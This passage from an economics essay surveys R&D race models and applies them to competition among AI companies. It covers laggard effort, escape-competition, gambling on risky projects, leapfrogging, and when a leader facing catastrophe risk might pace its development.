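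A slow response does not prove either kind of complacency. *Schumpeterian Competition and Diseconomies of Scope* (Bresnahan, Greenstein and Henderson, 2012) studies how IBM responded to the personal computer and Microsoft to the internet. Both companies were well managed, soon recognised the threat and invested heavily. IBM's new division would have been the world's third-largest computer company on its own, and Microsoft's internet group grew to more than 4,000 people. But the old and new businesses had to share assets such as the company's reputation, and their managers fought over how to use them. Both companies eventually merged the new units back into the existing organisation.

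To tell calculated complacency from organisational complacency, one has to know both what a leader spends and what it gets for the money. Henderson (1993), in *Underinvestment and Incompetence as Responses to Radical Innovation*, examined both for companies that built machines for printing circuit patterns onto chips. Established firms invested more than newcomers in incremental improvements, as the economic models predict. But when they attempted radical innovations, their research was much less productive than the newcomers', which points to organisational problems.

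A leader that has eased off by calculation should speed up as soon as its lead becomes dangerously small, while one with organisational problems may react late or achieve little despite a large budget. Internal records could show whether managers judged a project unprofitable or dismissed it without fair consideration because it threatened an existing product. Google's hesitation before ChatGPT, often cited as an AI example of organisational complacency, could also have been a calculated attempt to protect its search business.

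If the leader has eased off deliberately and can still respond in time, the laggard will often catch up without overtaking it. If the leader cannot respond well even when it wants to, the laggard has a much better chance of overtaking it.

### How far behind is too far

The main objection to this view is that a laggard far enough behind stops trying. In the race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied, the laggard quits once it has no hope of becoming the favourite, but in Doraszelski's race it keeps trying however far behind it is.

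Much of the disagreement comes from fixed costs. Doraszelski assumed that the first small amount of research costs almost nothing, so even a firm with poor prospects does some. In the earlier example of a race for a prize of 100, a newcomer is better off leaving if it has to pay more than 5 a year to take part, on top of its research. If the prize doubles to 200, that limit rises to 20.

A laggard can also reduce its effort without quitting. In Doraszelski's main example with constant returns, a laggard facing a leader with a knowledge stock of 0.5 responds to the leader's further progress by working harder if its own stock is above about 0.31, because the race will soon be over and it will not have to sustain the higher spending for long. If its stock is much smaller, it cuts back, though it still works harder than the leader. When Doraszelski made the prize ten times larger, the laggard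 responded to the leader's progress with more effort whatever its own stock, and when he made it ten times smaller, the laggard always cut back. So no single gap, in months or test scores, marks the point at which an AI laggard starts cutting back.

### Close races and the money for safety

Some people who study AI risk have used this view to predict how close the AI race will be. If laggards innovate more than leaders, they should keep closing the gap, and no company will stay far ahead for long. Leading companies would then have little to spare for the alignment tax, the extra time and money it takes to make a system safe. A more cautious version combines this view with the discouragement effect and predicts that small gaps tend to close, while a large enough gap leaves the leader with almost no competition.

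The prediction of close races follows more naturally from Doraszelski's model, in which the gap in knowledge usually shrinks. It does not follow from Reinganum's, in which the next drastic innovation gives its winner the whole market. But a leader in Doraszelski's model also has more slack than the argument implies. In the simulation where the laggard started with nothing, the leader did less research throughout and still won 72% of the time. An AI leader with a similar advantage could put some of the savings into safety, though it would have less to spare as the laggard caught up.

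## The view that rivals invest most when they are level

When two firms sell equally good products, price competition can leave both with almost no profit. A firm that moves ahead then gains a lot, while a laggard that catches up gains little. If a leader earns 8 a year, level firms earn 2 each and a laggard earns 1, a step forward raises a level firm's yearly profit by 6 but a laggard's by only 1. Economists call the level firm's incentive to move ahead the escape-competition effect.

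*Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) made this effect central to a model of economic growth. In the model, each industry has two firms in an endless race. A laggard has to draw level before it can lead, but a single success closes any gap. When the model's parameters roughly matched the postwar American economy, level firms did more research than leaders. A leader that is far ahead already earns nearly all the profit in its industry, so another step would add little to its profit.

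Level firms don't always do the most research in this model. If each step is tiny and customers see the two products as different, a laggard ten steps behind does about ten times as much research as the leader, because one success would make up all ten steps.

### The value of being ahead, level or behind

*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) uses a simpler version in which the leader is never more than one step ahead. If the leader takes another step, the laggard immediately learns the previous one and stays one step behind. The leader therefore gains nothing from research and does none.

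Let *V*₁, *V*₀ and *V*₋₁ be what a firm is worth when it is ahead, level or behind. A leader earns *π*₁ a year, a level firm earns *π*₀ and a laggard earns nothing. A level firm takes *n*₀ steps a year on average and pays *n*₀²/2 a year for the research. A laggard takes *n*₋₁ steps a year at a cost of *n*₋₁²/2, plus *h* steps a year that it gets free by copying. If the interest rate is *r*, the three values satisfy:

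- Ahead: *rV*₁ = *π*₁ − (*n*₋₁ + *h*)(*V*₁ − *V*₀)
- Level: *rV*₀ = *π*₀ + *n*₀(*V*₁ − *V*₀) − *n*₀(*V*₀ − *V*₋₁) − *n*₀²/2
- Behind: *rV*₋₁ = (*n*₋₁ + *h*)(*V*₀ − *V*₋₁) − *n*₋₁²/2

The left side of each equation is the yearly return on the firm's value. The right side is the firm's profit, plus the expected gain from its own progress, minus its research cost and the expected loss from its rival's progress. In the equation for level firms, the second *n*₀ is the rival's effort, which equals the firm's own because the firms are alike.

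A little more effort costs *n* per unit, so a firm increases its effort until *n* equals the value of the next step. This means that *n*₀ = *V*₁ − *V*₀ and *n*₋₁ = *V*₀ − *V*₋₁. Subtracting each equation from the one above it then gives the two efforts:

- Level: *n*₀²/2 + (*r* + *h*)*n*₀ = *π*₁ − *π*₀
- Behind: *n*₋₁²/2 + (*r* + *h* + *n*₀)*n*₋₁ = *π*₀ + *n*₀²/2

Tougher competition lowers *π*₀, the profit of a level firm. A level firm then has more to gain by moving ahead, so *n*₀ rises. A laggard has less to gain by drawing level, so *n*₋₁ falls, though the chance of taking the lead later partly offsets this. Economists call the laggard's response the Schumpeterian effect, after Joseph Schumpeter, who is often credited with the idea that competition can weaken the incentive to innovate.

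### Why innovation first rises and then falls

If the interest rate is zero, the equations have exact solutions:

- Level: *n*₀ = √(*h*² + 2(*π*₁ − *π*₀)) − *h*
- Behind: *n*₋₁ = √(*h*² + *n*₀² + 2*π*₁) − *h* − *n*₀

Suppose a leader earns 1 a year and a laggard copies 0.4 steps a year. How much level firms earn depends on how tough competition is.

| Profit of each level firm | Effort of each level firm | Laggard's effort | Share of time level | Steps per year, both firms |
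| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 (no price competition) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 41% | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 33% | 1.13 |
| 0 (full price competition) | 1.07 | 0.35 | 26% | 1.11 |

Level firms work harder than the laggard in every row, and the difference grows as competition gets tougher. Total innovation first rises with competition and then falls, a pattern economists call an inverted-U. When competition is weak, level firms are slow to break away, so the industry is often level and more competition mainly makes level firms work harder. When competition is fierce, one firm soon gets ahead and the discouraged laggard is slow to catch up, so more competition mainly makes laggards work less.

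The inverted-U in this example is very shallow, because the extra effort of level firms almost makes up for the lost effort of laggards. It also depends on the one-step limit. In the earlier model without this limit, Aghion, Harris and colleagues found that more competition almost always increased growth, and reduced it only when each innovation was much too large to fit the data on growth and research spending. The prediction that level firms work harder than leaders is therefore more robust than the inverted-U.

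### Looking for the curve in data

The 2005 study tested the inverted-U using data from 1973 to 1994 on 311 London-listed firms in 17 industries. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by the firms' US patents, giving more weight to patents that later patents cited often. They measured competition by profit margins, treating low margins as a sign of tough competition.

Industries with margins of about 5%, close to the middle of the sample, had the most patents. The fitted curve implies about 31% fewer patents at a margin of 1% and 70% fewer at 13%, roughly the two extremes in the data. Innovation can itself change how competitive an industry is, so the analysis also used changes in competition that came from privatisations, the European single market and rulings by Britain's competition authority, and the curve stayed much the same. Research spending followed a similar curve, but that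 sample was small and the result was not statistically significant.

They also tested two predictions about rank. More competitive industries had wider productivity gaps between the best firm and the rest, as expected if competition spurs level firms and discourages laggards. Industries with smaller gaps had more patents at every level of competition, and the curve relating patents to competition was steeper. But these are industry averages, and the study did not track whether individual firms changed their spending when they gained or lost a lead. *Understanding Perpetual R and D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2008) gives more direct evidence from experiments in which players invested most when they were close.

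In a later paper, *Competition and Innovation*, Hashmi (2013) did not find the curve among listed American manufacturers. Tougher competition was associated with slightly less innovation, even when he used exchange rates to isolate changes in competition that came from abroad. He suggested that firms were more level in British industries than in American ones, so competition spurred more firms in Britain and discouraged more in America. His data supported this, though he acknowledged that differences between the two samples might also explain the result.

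Gelman (2025) reanalysed the British data in *Reconsidering of "Competition and Innovation"* and found the inverted-U again, but the result was sensitive to the assumption that all industries share one curve. He also warned in an earlier version of the report that trends in patents may be weak evidence about innovation.

Even a real inverted-U would not prove that rank matters. Bonfatti, Bryce Campodonico and Pisano derived one from lenders' difficulty in recognising talent. When competition is weak and profits are high, less able innovators have a strong reason to pose as talented ones, which limits how much the talented can borrow. As competition cuts profits, fewer do so, and talented innovators can borrow and invest more. Beyond a certain point they can borrow all they need, and further competition only reduces their reward, so they invest less.

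### When the gap is wide

The one-step limit also leaves out anything a leader might do to make its lead last. In *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead*, Hörner (2004) studied an endless race in which the gap can keep growing, and found that competition is generally not fiercest when the firms are closest. A firm far enough ahead invests to put itself out of reach, while a firm that is behind invests both to regain the lead and to keep its rival from getting out of reach.

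Whether rivals invest most when they are level depends largely on whether a laggard has to repeat every step the leader took. Steinmetz (2008), in *Competition, Innovation and the Effect of Knowledge Accumulation*, assumes that it does. The leader then works harder as its lead grows, because a longer lead protects it from competing with a level rival. The laggard works less hard as it falls further behind, but still harder than the leader, so the lead tends to pass from one firm to the other. When Steinmetz also lets firms build up knowledge, as in Doraszelski's model, the leader relies more on what it already knows, and effort is highest when the firms are level.

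A leader may invest heavily only until the laggard gives up. In Piazza and Zheng's *Innovate to Lead or Innovate to Prevail* (2019), a laggard one step behind can leapfrog the leader, but a laggard two steps behind stops trying because the gap is too large. A leader that is one step ahead may therefore invest heavily to get two steps ahead. Neither firm then does any research until the leader's knowledge slowly spreads and the gap returns to one step. The leader's effort speeds up innovation for a while, but it leaves more industries where neither firm does research, which lowers growth across the economy.

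Piazza and Zheng also examined American firms that had led their industries at some time between 1962 and 2018, in the ten industries that spent most heavily on research. Once a leader had more than half the market or had led for at least ten years, its research tended to fall as its advantage grew. This fits their model, but research might also decline because an industry is running out of good ideas. We would need to know whether laggards stopped trying before the leader cut its research to tell these explanations apart.

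The same information distinguishes this late complacency from the kind in Doraszelski's model, where the laggard is still working hard. Here, the leader eases off because the laggard has stopped, and only spillovers can bring the laggard back. An AI leader that cut its research would probably be putting its lead in danger if its rivals were increasing their research, but the cut could mean that its lead was secure if they had already left the frontier.

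### Why cheap capital can favour the leader

Low interest rates make future profits more valuable, which should encourage every firm to invest. *Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth* (Liu, Mian and Sufi, 2022) found that this effect can be stronger for leaders than for laggards, even when both borrow at the same rate.

In their simplest example, a leader earns 1 a year, level firms earn 0.5 each and a laggard earns nothing. A firm that gets two steps ahead keeps the market forever, which is worth 10 at an interest rate of 10% and 20 at 5%. Research costs the same as in the equations above, but there is no copying.

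| Interest rate | Effort of each level firm | Effort of a leader one step ahead | Effort of a laggard one step behind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 3.79 | 3.75 | 1.96 |
| 5% | 7.61 | 7.59 | 3.84 |

When the rate falls from 10% to 5%, the leader and the laggard both double their effort, so the ratio between the two hardly changes, and cheaper capital does not make a laggard give up when it is only one step behind. The leader's increase is about twice as large in absolute terms because it needs only one more success to win the larger prize, while the discouragement effect holds the laggard back.

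Liu and colleagues get a stronger result from their full model, in which the gap can be any number of steps and the laggard has to close it one step at a time. Both firms invest when the gap is small. Beyond a certain gap the laggard stops investing, but the leader continues for a while to build a buffer in case spillovers help the laggard. Eventually the leader stops too, which they call the "lazy monopolist" effect.

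As the interest rate falls, both firms are willing to invest at wider gaps. But a laggard far behind would have to invest heavily for a long time just to draw level, and the leader becomes keener to avoid competing on level terms. As the rate approaches zero, almost every industry ends up with a gap so wide that the laggard has given up, and productivity grows only as fast as spillovers allow.

Liu and colleagues calculated that if the interest rate fell from 4% to 2%, the initial boost to productivity growth would last less than three months. *A Comment on "Low Interest Rates, Market Power, and Productivity Growth"* (Chikis, Goldberg and López-Salido, 2023) corrects an error in the time scale and adds a missing term to the calculation of growth. With both corrections, the boost lasts about 20 years and the gap between leaders and laggards grows much more slowly. The theory still holds, but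 a period of cheap capital could end long before laggards gave up.

The model also leaves out that investors may charge an AI laggard more than the leader, which would give the leader a further advantage.

### Whether AI fits the assumptions

The result about cheap capital holds only if laggards cannot skip stages. Liu and colleagues accept that if every innovation let the laggard leapfrog the leader, cheaper capital would always increase investment and growth. An AI laggard can skip some stages by starting with the best published methods and using distillation to copy some of the leader's progress. But it still has to build data centres and learn to run very large training runs. AI software therefore seems closer to the model in which one success closes any gap, and AI infrastructure closer to the one in which a laggard has to catch up step by step.

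Copying makes races level more often, which encourages investment, but it also shortens the time a leader can profit from its lead, which discourages it. In the earlier example with full price competition, raising the copying rate from 0.4 to 2 steps a year cuts each level firm's effort from 1.07 to 0.45. Aghion, Harris and colleagues found that a little copying usually increases growth, but a lot always reduces it. If AI laggards can copy a new model within weeks, even level companies may have little reason to pay for the next advance.

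Profit may rise more steeply with rank in some uses of AI than in others. *The Power Game* (2026), a draft paper on competition between two AI laboratories, distinguishes household uses, in which extra reliability eventually adds little, from long tasks, in which its value compounds. Suppose one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 99.9%. On a task of ten steps, the first succeeds about 90% of the time and the second about 99%, and many customers would accept either. On a task of 500 steps, the first succeeds less than 1% of the time and the second about 61%. A small lead is therefore worth far more in the market for long tasks, so companies that are level should compete hardest there.

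If this view is right, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had strong reasons to invest in November 2026, when their best AI models were nearly level, and any of them might invest less if it got well ahead or fell well behind. But most of the theoretical models behind this view have only two firms, whereas an AI company that draws level with one rival may still be behind another.

Most of these races also have no finish line, but some people expect AI to reach a point at which the leader's advantage becomes permanent, for example because its models can do nearly all of its research. Liu and colleagues' simple example has such a point, and in it a leader one step ahead works almost as hard as a firm that is level with its rival. An AI company that takes the lead may therefore keep spending heavily if it expects a finish line, but ease off if it expects an endless race.

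## The view that laggards overtake by gambling or by changing technology

A competitor's rank can affect which projects it funds, even if its budget stays the same. A laggard that follows the leader's plan at the leader's pace will stay behind. It may do better with a project that will probably fail but would carry it past the leader if it worked, such as an untried design, or with a reckless shortcut, such as skipping safety work. Cabral (2003), in *R&D Competition when firms Choose Variance*, modeled the idea from sports that the laggard has nothing to lose. In the model, firms in an endless race each choose between a steady and an erratic way to advance, and under certain conditions the leader chooses the steady one and the laggard the erratic one.

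### A race with one round left

Suppose one round remains and the laggard is one step behind. A safe project moves a firm forward 2 steps. A risky project moves it 0 or 4 steps with equal probability, an average of 2 steps as well. Whichever firm is ahead at the end wins everything.

| Leader's project | Laggard's project | Laggard's chance of winning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Safe | 0% |
| Safe | Risky | 50% |
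| The same risky project | Risky | 0% |
| An unrelated risky project | Risky | 25% |
| Risky | Safe | 50% |

If both firms play safe, the leader ends on 3 and the laggard on 2. If only the laggard gambles, it ends on 0 or 4 against the leader's 3, so it wins half the time. If the leader copies the gamble, both firms succeed or fail together and the leader stays ahead by 1. If the leader picks an unrelated gamble, the laggard wins only when its own gamble succeeds and the leader's fails.

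The laggard would gamble even at worse odds. If the chance of gaining 4 steps were only 30%, the risky project would gain 1.2 steps on average, and the leader's average lead at the end would grow from 1 step to 1.8. But the laggard would win 30% of the time instead of never. Gambling can therefore help a laggard overtake more often even when it leaves the laggard further behind on average.

The laggard has less reason to gamble if second place is worth something. Suppose winning is worth 100, finishing one step behind is worth 20 because some customers will still buy the product, and finishing further behind is worth nothing. Playing safe is worth 20 to the laggard, so it should gamble only if doing so gives it more than a 20% chance of winning. AI laggards with paying customers are in this position, while a start-up without customers has less to lose.

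*Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps* reaches a similar conclusion for contests in general. A contestant should make its results as variable as possible when it is in a weak position and as consistent as possible when it is in a strong one, though moderate variability is sometimes best.

### Why leaders imitate

In the table, the leader's best reply to a gamble is to copy it. Cabral's earlier model of two research paths shows why this can also be true in a longer race. A leader that is far ahead would lose more if the laggard caught up than it would gain from a longer lead, so it wants to keep the gap the same, which it can do by following the laggard's path. The laggard tries to choose a different path so that the gap can change. Cabral compared this to a sailing race between two boats, in which the leading boat "covers" the other by copying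 its moves.

If both paths are equally good, each firm has to be unpredictable, and in equilibrium it chooses each path half the time. In the example, if there is only one risky project and the firms choose at the same time, each firm also gambles half the time, and the laggard wins 25% of the time. If the leader could see the laggard's choice first, it would always copy that choice and the laggard would never win.

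A laggard can protect itself with a gamble the leader cannot copy. Even if the leader saw the gamble and replied with an unrelated one, the laggard would win 25% of the time. This gives laggards a reason to keep their plans secret and to choose projects that depend on something the leader lacks, such as a particular team or dataset.

The leading AI companies all build large language models with broadly similar methods. A general improvement in those methods helps all of them and may barely change their ranks, so a laggard that hopes to overtake through luck needs to try something else. But if one path is clearly much better, the laggard will choose it too, as happens in Cabral's model.

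Cabral also suspected that his result would become more complicated with more than two competitors, because a leader cannot copy several rivals at once if they take different approaches. If ten laggards pursue unrelated projects, each with a 5% chance of overtaking the leader, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 40%.

Rivals may also gamble when they are close. In *Go For Broke or Play it Safe?* (2004; journal version 2007), Cabral and Anderson studied a race in which the firms' choices affect how much the gap between them fluctuates but not its average direction. Patient firms play safe when far enough ahead and take risks when far enough behind. Under one condition, both firms also take risks when neither is far ahead, and one soon becomes dominant.

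Price competition could be a reason for this. In the earlier example, it cut level firms' profits to 2 each, while a leader earned 8 and a laggard 1. A coin toss to decide which firm leads would give each level firm an average profit of 4.5, so both would rather toss the coin than stay level.

### How long a laggard keeps gambling

Chang Liu's *Hail Mary Pass* (2023) added the option of quitting. Both firms pay a running cost, only the firm that is ahead can win, and the win comes at a random time. Liu proved that a laggard that stays in the race always gambles, however poor the gamble is on average. If the laggard played safe, the leader could do the same and keep the gap constant until it won, so the laggard would be paying with no chance of winning.

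Suppose the prize is 100, each firm pays 10 a year, the interest rate is 5% and the leader needs two years on average to win. Gambling yields the same average progress as safe work, but its results over a year have a standard deviation of six months of progress. About two-thirds of the time, a firm that gambles for a year ends up within six months of where safe work would have taken it. Liu's equations then give the gap at which the laggard quits.

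| Case | Gap at which the laggard quits |
| --- | --- |
| As described | 9.4 months |
| The gamble loses three months of progress a year on average | 7.8 months |
| The standard deviation is three months instead of six | 4.7 months |
| The prize is 200 instead of 100 | 13.2 months |

How widely the gamble's results vary matters more here than their average. If they didn't vary, the laggard would quit as soon as it fell behind, as in the race that Fudenberg and colleagues studied. A laggard's willingness to continue therefore depends partly on whether its field still offers big gambles. If AI progress came only from predictable increases in computing power, a laggard with fewer chips would have little reason to stay at the frontier.

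The leader plays safe in all four cases. If the gamble were better than safe work by more than about two months a year on average, both firms would always take it. If it were only slightly better, the leader would gamble only when the laggard was close to quitting, hoping to drive it out. A leader may therefore take on a risky project without feeling threatened.

### When an unusual method becomes cheaper

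Laggards may also choose unusual methods to save money. Andrews (2016), in *Two Ways to the Top*, gives the example of superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance when cold enough. In the mid-1980s, most researchers expected organic compounds to work at the highest temperatures. Two scientists at an IBM laboratory in Zurich, Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, tried a family of oxides called perovskites instead and easily beat the temperature record. Neither was an expert in organic compounds, and catching up with those who were would have taken a lot of time and money.

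In Andrews's model, the standard research method becomes more expensive as the laggard falls further behind, because the laggard has to learn more of what the leader already knows. A "crazy" method succeeds less often but costs the same however large the gap is. If either method succeeds, the laggard overtakes the leader.

Suppose overtaking is worth 100. The standard method has a 40% chance of success and costs 10 for every step of the gap, while the crazy method has a 25% chance and always costs 10. The standard method is worth 30 to a laggard one step behind, 20 at two steps and 10 at three. The crazy method is worth 15 at any gap, so the laggard switches to it at three steps. It would switch at a smaller gap if something made the standard method more expensive, as controls on chip exports may do for Chinese developers.

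Once the laggard switches, it stays with the crazy method until it succeeds. Its effort also no longer falls as the gap grows, because the gap no longer affects its costs. The leader can no longer discourage the laggard by moving further ahead, so it invests only for the extra profit from a better product.

The option to switch also affects firms that are close together. When Andrews made the crazy method slightly cheaper in simulations, distant laggards worked harder, but both firms worked less hard when the gap was small, because falling far behind had become less harmful and getting far ahead less profitable. If AI works the same way, subsidies for unconventional research could slightly reduce the effort of companies close to the frontier.

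Cabral's and Andrews's explanations lead to different predictions about copying. If published papers and distillation lower the cost of learning the leader's method, a laggard that chooses by cost should stay with that method for longer, while one that wants its results to differ from the leader's would still look for another.

### How countries leapfrog

A leader may also be so good at an old technology that it rejects a new one. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993), in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, used this idea to explain why economic leadership passes from one country to another. According to the estimates they cite, income per person was about 50% higher in the Netherlands than in Britain in 1700, but Britain was ahead by 1820. Britain was still ahead of the United States in 1870, but by 1950 American income per person was about 50% higher.

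Most of the time in their model, workers become more productive through practice. This favours the country that already makes the most goods, so its lead grows. Occasionally, a new technology arrives that everyone has to learn from scratch. It will eventually be better, but at first it is less productive than the old one is for experienced workers.

| | Leading country | Lagging country |
| --- | --- | --- |
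| Daily wage | 20 | 10 |
| Units per worker per day, old technology | 100 | 20 |
| Labour cost per unit, old technology | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Units per worker per day, new technology | 60 | 60 |
| Labour cost per unit, new technology | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Firms in the leading country keep the old technology because switching would raise their cost from 0.20 to 0.33. Firms in the lagging country adopt the new one because it lets them make the product for 0.17, below the leading country's 0.20, and they get better with practice. If the old technology can never produce more than 110 units per worker and the new one can eventually produce 200, the lagging country will overtake the leader. Brezis and colleagues suggest that something similar happened in the eighteenth century, when the Dutch, who led in shipping, banking and trade, showed little interest in cotton spinning and the poorer English took it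 up.

The leading country's firms are acting rationally. Brezis and colleagues assume that practical knowledge spreads among firms within a country but does not cross its borders. A firm that adopted the new technology early would bear the cost of learning but share the benefits with its competitors, so every firm waits. A well-informed government could do better by subsidising early adoption.

This argument is weaker for AI companies. A company that can keep what it learns to itself has a reason to accept lower productivity now for higher productivity later, and it can start with a small team. But AI researchers often change employers and take their knowledge with them, so the leader may still not get the full benefit of exploring a new method.

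### What prevents leapfrogging

Brezis and colleagues list four conditions for a lagging country to leapfrog:

- Wages are much lower in the lagging country.
- The new technology seems unproductive to people experienced in the old one.
- Experience with the old technology is not very useful for the new one.
- The new technology eventually becomes much more productive.

In the example, if the leading country's wage were 15 instead of 20, producing with its old technology would cost 0.15 per unit, and the lagging country could not compete at 0.17. Low wages probably help an AI laggard less, because it spends much of its money on chips. But it may have another advantage, since its chips and researchers have less valuable work to give up. A leader that moves chips and researchers to an unproven method loses revenue or progress on its current models, while a start-up without a product loses very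 little.

The third condition could easily fail in AI. If experience with the old technology let the leading country's workers make 110 units with the new one from the start, its firms would switch immediately. AI leaders know how to prepare data, keep thousands of chips working together and find faults in long training runs. Much of this knowledge would probably help with other methods. A new approach threatens the leaders most if it makes these skills irrelevant.

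Leapfrogging also becomes harder if the new method works best at the leader's scale. The model by Brezis and colleagues omits this because labour is its only input. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. At the scale of large training runs in 2017, the estimated difference was 77 times.

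A laggard with few chips might therefore find a better method but gain much less from it than a leader could. The method might also look unimpressive in a small experiment, so the leader could overlook it for a while. But the same study found that two kinds of improvement help equally at any scale. One is the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model during training, and the other is the later refinements of the transformer, which it tested as a group.

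### Two bets on world models

Some researchers think the next major advance will come from world models, which learn to predict how an environment changes and what effect an action would have. Yann LeCun left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025 and is now betting on world models at a start-up, AMI Labs. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) puts the bet at $1.03 billion.

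AMI Labs is mainly a test of whether experience with language models carries over to world models. If world models require very different skills, the leading companies' experience will protect them less. But some of the people working on alternatives used to work on language models. AP's *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026) describes Louis Castricato, a computer scientist who felt he was reaching a dead end after more than seven years of studying language models. If researchers like him can switch successfully, the leading companies could move their own staff to the new method or hire people who already know it.

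The early results do not settle the question. According to Tech Times, papers from LeCun's circle in May 2026 showed that current models of this kind were still brittle. Brezis and colleagues would expect a promising new technology to start out worse than the old one, but a technology that never becomes good would also start out worse.

AMI Labs' secrecy fits the idea that laggards prefer bets that rivals cannot copy. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, says that the company does not discuss its product plans and that companies keep such secrets to delay competition. However, the leaders are developing world models too. Google DeepMind announced one, Genie 3, in August 2025. It generates scenes that users can explore, whereas LeCun's approach predicts more abstract features of what will happen.

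AMI Labs is less clearly a gamble in Cabral's sense. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that LeCun thinks large language models are a dead end. Someone who believes this would choose another method even if he were leading the race. Cabral's theory makes the stronger prediction that a laggard will sometimes choose a method it considers slightly worse because the leader is not using it.

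World Labs, another start-up that builds world models, is a better test of whether a new method needs more scale than a newcomer has. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li leads the company, which began in 2024. In September 2026, World Labs (2026) announced an agreement to join the chip maker AMD, expected to close by the end of the year, and said its next stage required "scaling our efforts, scaling our reach, and getting closer to the hardware". This suggests that a good idea and an expert team were not enough to pursue the method at full scale, though the company may have had other reasons to sell. It also suggests that a newcomer can get that scale from a partner without losing the method to the current AI leaders.

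Even if one of these companies overtook the leaders, its success would be weak evidence that laggards gamble because of their rank. With enough unrelated bets, one is likely to succeed whatever the companies' reasons for making them, and people soon forget the ones that fail. It would be better to compare the odds of success that leaders and laggards gave their projects when they approved them, including the projects that failed. If the theory is right, the same company should accept longer odds when it is behind than when it is in the lead.

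## The view that a leader facing shared danger may slow down

Powerful AI might cause a disaster that ruins every company, including the one that built it. In a patent race, by contrast, a rival's progress can cost a firm its profits but cannot destroy the firm. Much of the danger from AI comes from the most capable model, so the leader adds to it by advancing, while a laggard that only catches up adds little. A leader may therefore want to slow down even with a rival close behind.

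### Racing and pacing

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) worked out when this reason is strong enough. Two firms each choose a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), which they can change at any time. Safety, the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1. Only when the frontier is above that level can a disaster strike, which could happen at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The risk per unit of time, or hazard, may grow as the frontier moves further above safety. The hazard continues while the leader pauses, because its existing model stays dangerous until safety catches up.

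A firm's profit depends on its own capability, *A*, and its rival's, *B*:

profit = *e*^(*αA* − *βB*)

Each unit of capability raises a firm's own profit at rate *α* and lowers its rival's at rate *β*. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more if they advance together. Development costs nothing, so a laggard saves no money by giving up, and the discouragement effect can have little influence.

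Fudenberg and Koh compare two plans. Under the racing plan, both firms always go at full speed. Under the pacing plan, the laggard still races, which adds no danger because danger depends only on the frontier. The leader may race for a while, but then pauses until safety or its rival catches up. If the frontier is exactly at the safety level, the leader moves at speed *g* instead of pausing. Once the firms are tied and safety has caught up, both move at speed *g*. The laggard therefore catches up without overtaking the leader.

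The choice between the plans depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety level exactly as valuable as it is under the actual, changing one. Two comparisons give the cutoffs:

- If both firms race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β*. If both pace, profits grow at *g*(*α* − *β*). Racing together therefore adds (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to growth, and pacing together is better when the hazard is higher than that.
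- If the rival races whatever happens, a firm that paces gives up (1 − *g*)*α* in growth and gets no restraint in return. Pacing alone is worthwhile only when the hazard is higher than this larger amount.

| Effective hazard | Is racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Yes | No |
| Between the cutoffs | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | No | Yes |

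Between the cutoffs, firms that start tied at the safety level would both prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. AI executives have described their own position similarly. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

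### What slowing down costs the leader

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, the discount rate *r* is 3 and *g* is ½, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the safety level with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader slows to half speed, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The first two values below come from Fudenberg and Koh, and the third follows from their formulas.

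| Leader's choice | Rival's choice once level | Value to the leader, per unit of current profit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Race | Never draws level | 0.3448 |
| Slow down until level, then race | Race | 0.3396 |
| Slow down until level, then pace | Pace | 0.3699 |

If the rival always races, a leader that slows down gives up its lead for only a brief period of safety and loses 1.5%. It gains 7% if the rival would pace after catching up. A leader that can immediately see what the rival does should therefore slow down if it thinks the rival is more than about 17% likely to pace.

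In this example, a larger lead makes the leader less willing to slow down. The rival would take longer to catch up, so the leader would lose profit for longer before the rival slowed down too. With a lead of more than about 0.29, the leader does better by racing than by slowing down immediately, even if the rival is certain to slow down later. Above the upper cutoff, this limit disappears because the leader gains from avoiding the danger even if the rival never slows down.

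Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because it reduces the ground a firm gains by racing against one that paces. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 above the safety level, raising *g* from ½ to ¾ lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, and racing is no longer an equilibrium. Greater patience also favours pacing when the hazard grows with the frontier's distance above safety. But if the frontier is already far above safety, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that the leader keeps racing. AI companies may already be in that position, but nobody has a measure of safety that could show whether they are.

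These results assume Markov strategies, which exclude truces backed by threats. Fudenberg and Koh also allowed truces in which both firms pace until one cheats, and then race forever. Below the upper cutoff, this threat sustains permanent pacing only if both firms prefer pacing to racing, which is the same condition as before, so threats cannot sustain pacing when the danger is too low.

### Why hidden models make restraint harder

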